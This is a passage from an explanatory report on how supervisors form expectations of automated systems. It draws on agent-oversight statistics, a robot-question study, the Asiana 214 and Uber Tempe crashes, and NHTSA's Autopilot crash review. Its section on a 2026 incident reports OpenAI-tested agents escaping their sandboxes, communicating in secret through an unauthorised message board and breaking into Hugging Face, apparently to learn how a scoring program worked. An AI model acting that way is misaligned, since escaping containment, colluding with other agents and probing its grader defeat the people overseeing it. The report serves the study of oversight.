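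Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. Some human involvement was apparent in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. One reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as tasks get longer. People were therefore less involved in the work where mistakes are probably hardest to spot.

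Interrupting an agent instead of approving its actions beforehand is risky when an action cannot be undone, because an interruption comes too late once the agent has emailed a customer. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions in the sample, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. A supervisor could reasonably keep approval for those and let the rest run. Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see whether a customer had people reviewing the work later.

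Anthropic uses its findings to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action, warning that they would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer. The experiments on overreliance partly support this, since people often approve plausible work without finding the fault. But the company sells the product and reports its own data, and its logs do not show that interrupting the system catches more faults than approving each action would. Use has also grown quickly. A later Anthropic report, covering about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, which is a long time for anyone to watch closely.

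### What people would ask a household robot

Logs of approvals and interruptions do not show what supervisors would have liked to know. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people directly. Each participant watched four or five short videos of robots doing housework and read two reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. After each video or report, participants wrote four questions they would want the robot to be able to answer and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5.

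The researchers sorted the resulting 1,893 questions into 12 categories. The table shows five of them.

| Category | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the task | "What temperature did you cook the food at?" | 21.4% |
| Abilities | "Can you do that faster?" | 12.6% |
| Reasons | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" | 9.8% |
| Sources of knowledge | "How does the robot know when the food is ready to be served?" | 6.4% |
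| Possible problems | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" | 6.1% |

Questions about possible problems, including how the robot makes sure it acts correctly, were among the less common but had the highest average importance rating, 4.01. Questions about how the robot knew something were also rated highly. Why-questions averaged 3.58, the second-lowest rating.

This may count less than it seems to against explanation methods that start from "why?", because the videos mostly showed robots succeeding. People ask why when something surprises them, and these participants saw little that was surprising. A supervisor whose drone has just abandoned a survey would probably want to know why more than someone watching a robot fold a shirt would. The participants also rated only their own questions.

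The high rating for possible problems points to a gap in those methods. The drone's program cannot answer "What would you do if the wind rose?" from a trace of one flight alone. It would have to apply its rules to an imagined situation or run a simulation. The answer could be more useful than a later explanation, because a supervisor who learns before take-off that a wind warning will end the survey will not wrongly expect the drone to continue.

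People's questions depended on what they had already seen. Questions about details of the task made up 36 per cent of those asked after the written reports but only 16 per cent of those asked after the videos. A supervisor who returns to finished work is more like someone reading a report than someone watching a video, and may need the basic facts before she can ask for reasons.

Participants' questions also varied with their experience of robots. The 76 with little experience devoted 23.3 per cent of their questions to details of the task and 9.8 per cent to the state of the surroundings, such as whether any food had expired. The 24 with more experience devoted 15.7 and 3.1 per cent to these topics, and asked more about possible problems and how the robot made decisions. People may learn from experience where robots tend to fail, or those who already think about such failures may seek out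 robots. Wachowiak and colleagues compared different people at one point in time, and nobody saw the same robot do the same job twice, so the study cannot show what an owner would ask after living with a robot for a year.

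## Accident and incident investigations

Usage records can show that a driver looked away from the road, but they seldom show what she expected the car to do. After a serious accident, investigators can compare recorded data with the account of the person supervising the system. This helps show what the system was doing, why that person's expectations seemed justified, and what earlier explanation might have changed the outcome.

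### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco flew too low and too slowly, hit the seawall in front of the runway and broke apart. Three of the 291 passengers died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain new to the 777, and an instructor sat beside him. The US National Transportation Safety Board wrote in its accident report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), that the captain had a "faulty mental model" of the aircraft's automation. He expected the autothrottle, which moves the levers that control engine power, to maintain his chosen airspeed, but it had stopped doing so more than a minute before the crash.

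A 777 can control its speed automatically in two ways. The autothrottle can adjust the engines, or the autopilot can raise or lower the nose. The autothrottle controls speed only in its speed mode. It left that mode, and did not return to it, through the following steps:

1. The pilot set a target altitude of 3,000 feet, in case he had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already well below that.
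2. He was still too high for a normal landing, so he selected a mode called "flight level change" to descend faster. This mode flies the aircraft to the target altitude, which was above him. The aircraft therefore began to climb, and the autothrottle switched to a mode that added power for the climb.
3. About three seconds later, he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers back to idle.
4. Because he had overridden the autothrottle, it switched to "hold" mode, in which it does not move the levers. With the autopilot off too, no automatic system was controlling the speed.
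5. He asked for the flight directors, which display steering guidance, to be off. If both pilots' flight directors had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have returned to speed mode. The instructor switched off only one.

In the 77 seconds between the change to hold mode and the impact, the speed fell past the target of 137 knots to a low of about 103.

According to Rosenkrans's *Lasting Impact* (2015), the pilot mistakenly believed that the autothrottle would resume controlling speed after he overrode it, and that it would in any case wake up to prevent the aircraft from flying too slowly. The 777 has a wake-up feature, but it doesn't work in hold mode. His expectation seemed reasonable because, according to Claims Journal's *Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn’t Understand to Idle* (2013), the protection works in most modes. He also thought it resembled a feature of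 the Airbus he had flown before.

Other experts had made the same mistake. Albright, an aviation writer who quotes the board's report at length, includes interviews with Asiana's instructors, one of whom predicted that the levers would move forward again once the pilot let go of them. In 2010, a US Federal Aviation Administration test pilot with 500 hours in the 777 was alarmed when a Boeing 787 with similar logic failed to maintain its speed.

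A ground instructor told investigators that he had mentioned the problem to a class that included the Asiana pilot. According to FlightGlobal, the instructor had seen the autothrottle fail to maintain speed three times but did not understand why, and he called it an "anomaly". A student who hears about an anomaly may expect a rare malfunction. A useful explanation would have given the rule that the autothrottle never controls speed in hold mode, and that overriding it during a flight level change puts it in that mode.

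### What could have corrected the pilot's expectation

The cockpit displays showed the change as the word "HOLD" with a green box around it for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. The label was accurate, but it could only help a pilot who saw it and knew what it meant for speed. A spoken message such as "autothrottle not controlling speed" would have directly contradicted the pilot's expectation.

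An explanation could also have helped earlier, when the aircraft unexpectedly started to climb. He overrode it within seconds. If he had heard "climbing to 3,000 feet", he might have realised that his own altitude setting had caused the climb and chosen a different mode. But the pilots were busy and tired, and might have missed another message.

The pilots could have discovered the problem without any explanation by looking at the airspeed. The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice that it was low, and the pilot flying took at least 24. The board's investigators thought that the pilots' expectations had influenced where they looked, similar to what happened in the cockpit experiments on complacency. Albright suggests that a pilot with a hand resting on the thrust levers would also have felt that they were at idle.

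A low-speed alarm sounded 11 seconds before impact, and the instructor added power about four seconds later. Tests showed the aircraft could probably have avoided hitting the ground if the crew had begun to climb away when the alarm sounded. The manufacturer had designed the alarm for cruising at altitude, where pilots have more time. The board called for an alarm suited to landing that would account for the aircraft's height and how long its engines take to respond.

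### Was the design also at fault?

The autothrottle worked as Boeing had designed it, so the pilot's expectation was wrong, but that does not mean the design was good. The board's list of probable causes included the crew's handling of the descent, their failure to monitor the airspeed and the accidental loss of speed control. The contributing factors included the complexity of the automation and inadequate descriptions of it in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training. The board favoured a simpler design and better training.

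KQED reports that Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the airspeed, but argued that the autothrottle should have maintained a safe speed even in hold mode. Robert Sumwalt, a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, said of the rule about hold mode that "nowhere in the documentation is it clear", according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

Some facts also weigh against putting most of the blame on the design. The pilots had an airspeed display in front of them, and the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014) notes that Boeing's 777s had used automatic throttles for 18 years. But when instructors and a test pilot share a mistaken expectation, the cause is unlikely to be one person's carelessness. Explaining the rule to each pilot would help, but changing the design would also protect pilots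 who forgot it.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructed how the software had classified her. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when it first detected her.

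| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Not yet detected | None | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects the pedestrian |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | |
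| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | One-second delay begins |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Delay ends, alert sounds and car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Operator starts to steer |

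The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and had to predict her path as if it had just detected a new object. It treated unknown objects as stationary, and vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane as following that lane. As a result, it did not predict from her steady movement across the road that she would enter the car's path.

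By a rough estimate from the recorded speeds, the car could have stopped in time, within Uber's own braking limits, if the software had recognised 2.6 seconds before impact that she was crossing. The car was then about 50 metres from her and moving at 19.9 metres per second. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could increase, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. It would have travelled about 26 metres in that time and another 16 before stopping, for a total of 42 metres.

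At 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 22 metres left, the software predicted a collision. But Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real, or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact.

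Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The built-in braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three.

### What the Tempe operator expected

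The operator's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The board found that she was looking towards her mobile phone for much of the trip, including most of the last six seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes.

The direction of her gaze does not show exactly what she expected. She may have thought that the car would avoid obstacles, or that it would warn her if it could not. She had some grounds for either belief, since she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and the car had alerted her earlier that evening when it was handing back control. She took over within three seconds. But by the rule of three, even 73 trips without a serious failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4 per cent per trip, and an alert that the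 software is disengaging does not show that the car will also warn of a pedestrian.

In this case, the system's logic was faulty. A supervisor would have been right to expect a car to slow down for someone crossing an open road, but she would also have needed to know that this car might not. The board nevertheless named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures and oversight as contributing factors. Uber knew that its software was unfinished and relied on the operator to catch the software's mistakes. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

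A written explanation on the tablet would not have helped the operator, who was looking elsewhere. A sound 5.2 seconds before impact, with a message such as "unidentified object ahead", might have made her look up. It would not have needed to explain the software's reasoning, since she could have seen the pedestrian. But operators would soon have learned to ignore frequent alerts about harmless objects. Volvo's simulation suggests that its standard collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact.

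Uber could also have explained the software's limitations before the drive. It is uncertain whether this would have changed the operator's behaviour, because the board ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor in the crash. Someone may know that a car can fail and still stop watching after many uneventful trips. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had recently gone from two people in each test car to one, which left nobody else to notice that the operator was distracted. It also reports Uber's claim that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

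### Crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began an investigation in 2021 after several Teslas using Autopilot had hit stationary emergency vehicles, according to its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) divides them as follows.

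| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off automatic steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully engaged or was unrelated | 81 | 7 |
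| Investigators could not tell | 131 | 4 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

Many of the frontal crashes left time to react. For 109 of them, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents covered by another analysis, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

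These figures suggest that drivers expected Autopilot to handle hazards that it could not. NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between drivers' expectations and the system's capabilities. It blamed the gap partly on Tesla's design, which let Autopilot operate in many situations but did little to make drivers pay attention. A driver could satisfy Autopilot's attention checks and still crash without reacting. NHTSA also thought that the name "Autopilot" might lead people to overestimate what the car could do.

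However, late braking does not prove that a driver had a mistaken belief. As with the distracted drivers in the filmed studies, some may have known they should watch the road but failed to do so. Calling the problem an expectation gap may therefore overstate what better explanations alone could achieve.

The accidental loss of automatic steering resembles the Asiana accident more closely. A driver could turn the wheel hard enough to switch off automatic steering while the car continued to control its speed. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the automatic steering switched off. An immediate, clear statement that the car had stopped steering might have helped these drivers.

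An explanation during the drive could help less with an obstacle that Autopilot had not detected, because the car would have nothing to report. The driver would need to know beforehand which obstacles Autopilot might miss, and would still need to watch for them. Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 for a software update to strengthen Autopilot's controls for keeping drivers attentive. NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024 and opened another into whether the recall had worked. Quartz reports that the regulator was concerned about crashes in updated cars and the results of its own preliminary tests. Changing how a system holds drivers' attention may therefore leave part of the problem unsolved.

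### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to isolate it. The agents could work together, although the sandboxes gave their supervisors a reason to assume otherwise. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, writes that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes communicated through an unauthorised message board.

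Three investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded from the agents' recorded reasoning and messages that the agents' main purpose was apparently to learn how the scoring program worked. Earlier public accounts had suggested that the agents were looking for answers to the test. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers more securely would not remove the motive to learn about the scoring program.

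Investigators need to check the records carefully because a model's stated reasons may omit what influenced it and because the records themselves may be fake. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

Asking a single agent for an explanation might not have revealed that the agents were in contact. The supervisors needed evidence of whether the sandboxes were isolated, such as an alert from separate software when one sandbox exchanged data with another. A timely alert could have corrected their assumption of isolation before anyone understood why the agents had made contact. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations also to establish whether agents deceived people and whether particular training had reinforced the misbehaviour. That would require much deeper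 access than reading a selection of transcripts.

### Hindsight and missing cases

Investigators know how each case ended, which makes warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. The Asiana crew should have abandoned the landing at 500 feet, because the engines were at idle and the aircraft was descending too fast. Yet the board noted that pilots continue about 97 per cent of unstable approaches to a landing. The crew's decision broke the airline's rules, but most crews who make it land safely. The Tempe operator had likewise looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same road earlier that evening without incident.

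People's memories may also change once they know the outcome. The Asiana pilot remembered considering flight level change mode but could not recall whether he had selected it. Investigators used recorder data to settle that question, and data from the tablet to settle questions about the Tempe operator's account. Neither source recorded what the person believed, so investigators had to infer this from interviews and behaviour.

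A larger problem is that investigators mostly see failures. Suppose a car's software misses 1,000 hazards and its drivers notice 990 of them in time. If the other ten lead to crashes, an investigator who studies only those crashes will see that supervision failed every time, although drivers caught 99 per cent of the misses. Crash reports also leave out people who have mistaken expectations of the system but never crash.

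The Asiana investigation happened to uncover some of these missing cases. The ground instructor had seen the autothrottle fail to maintain speed three times, and the test pilot had seen similar behaviour in 2010. Both survived to report these events, presumably because somebody noticed the falling speed and acted. If airlines had collected and explained such events, they might have corrected other pilots' expectations before the crash.

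For the same reason, NHTSA's 956 crashes do not give a crash rate. The count is also incomplete, because in most cases Tesla's cars automatically reported a crash only if it set off an airbag or similar device, and airbags inflate in only about 18 per cent of crashes reported to US police. NHTSA therefore relied on details such as how long each hazard had been visible, which can show that a crash was avoidable but not how often such crashes happen.

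Investigators also cannot repeat an accident with a better explanation. Simulations can address part of the question. Volvo used them to test its brakes, and test pilots used them to repeat the Asiana approach and see whether it could be flown safely. Neither exercise shows whether a warning would have changed the mind of a tired pilot or a distracted operator.

Records of successful interventions could supply some of the missing evidence. Uber asked its operators to mark each time they took control and to say whether the situation was potentially hazardous. Engineers can replay such an event in a simulator to estimate whether the car would have crashed without the operator. The records would still omit hazards that an operator avoided but didn't report, and they would include some unnecessary takeovers.
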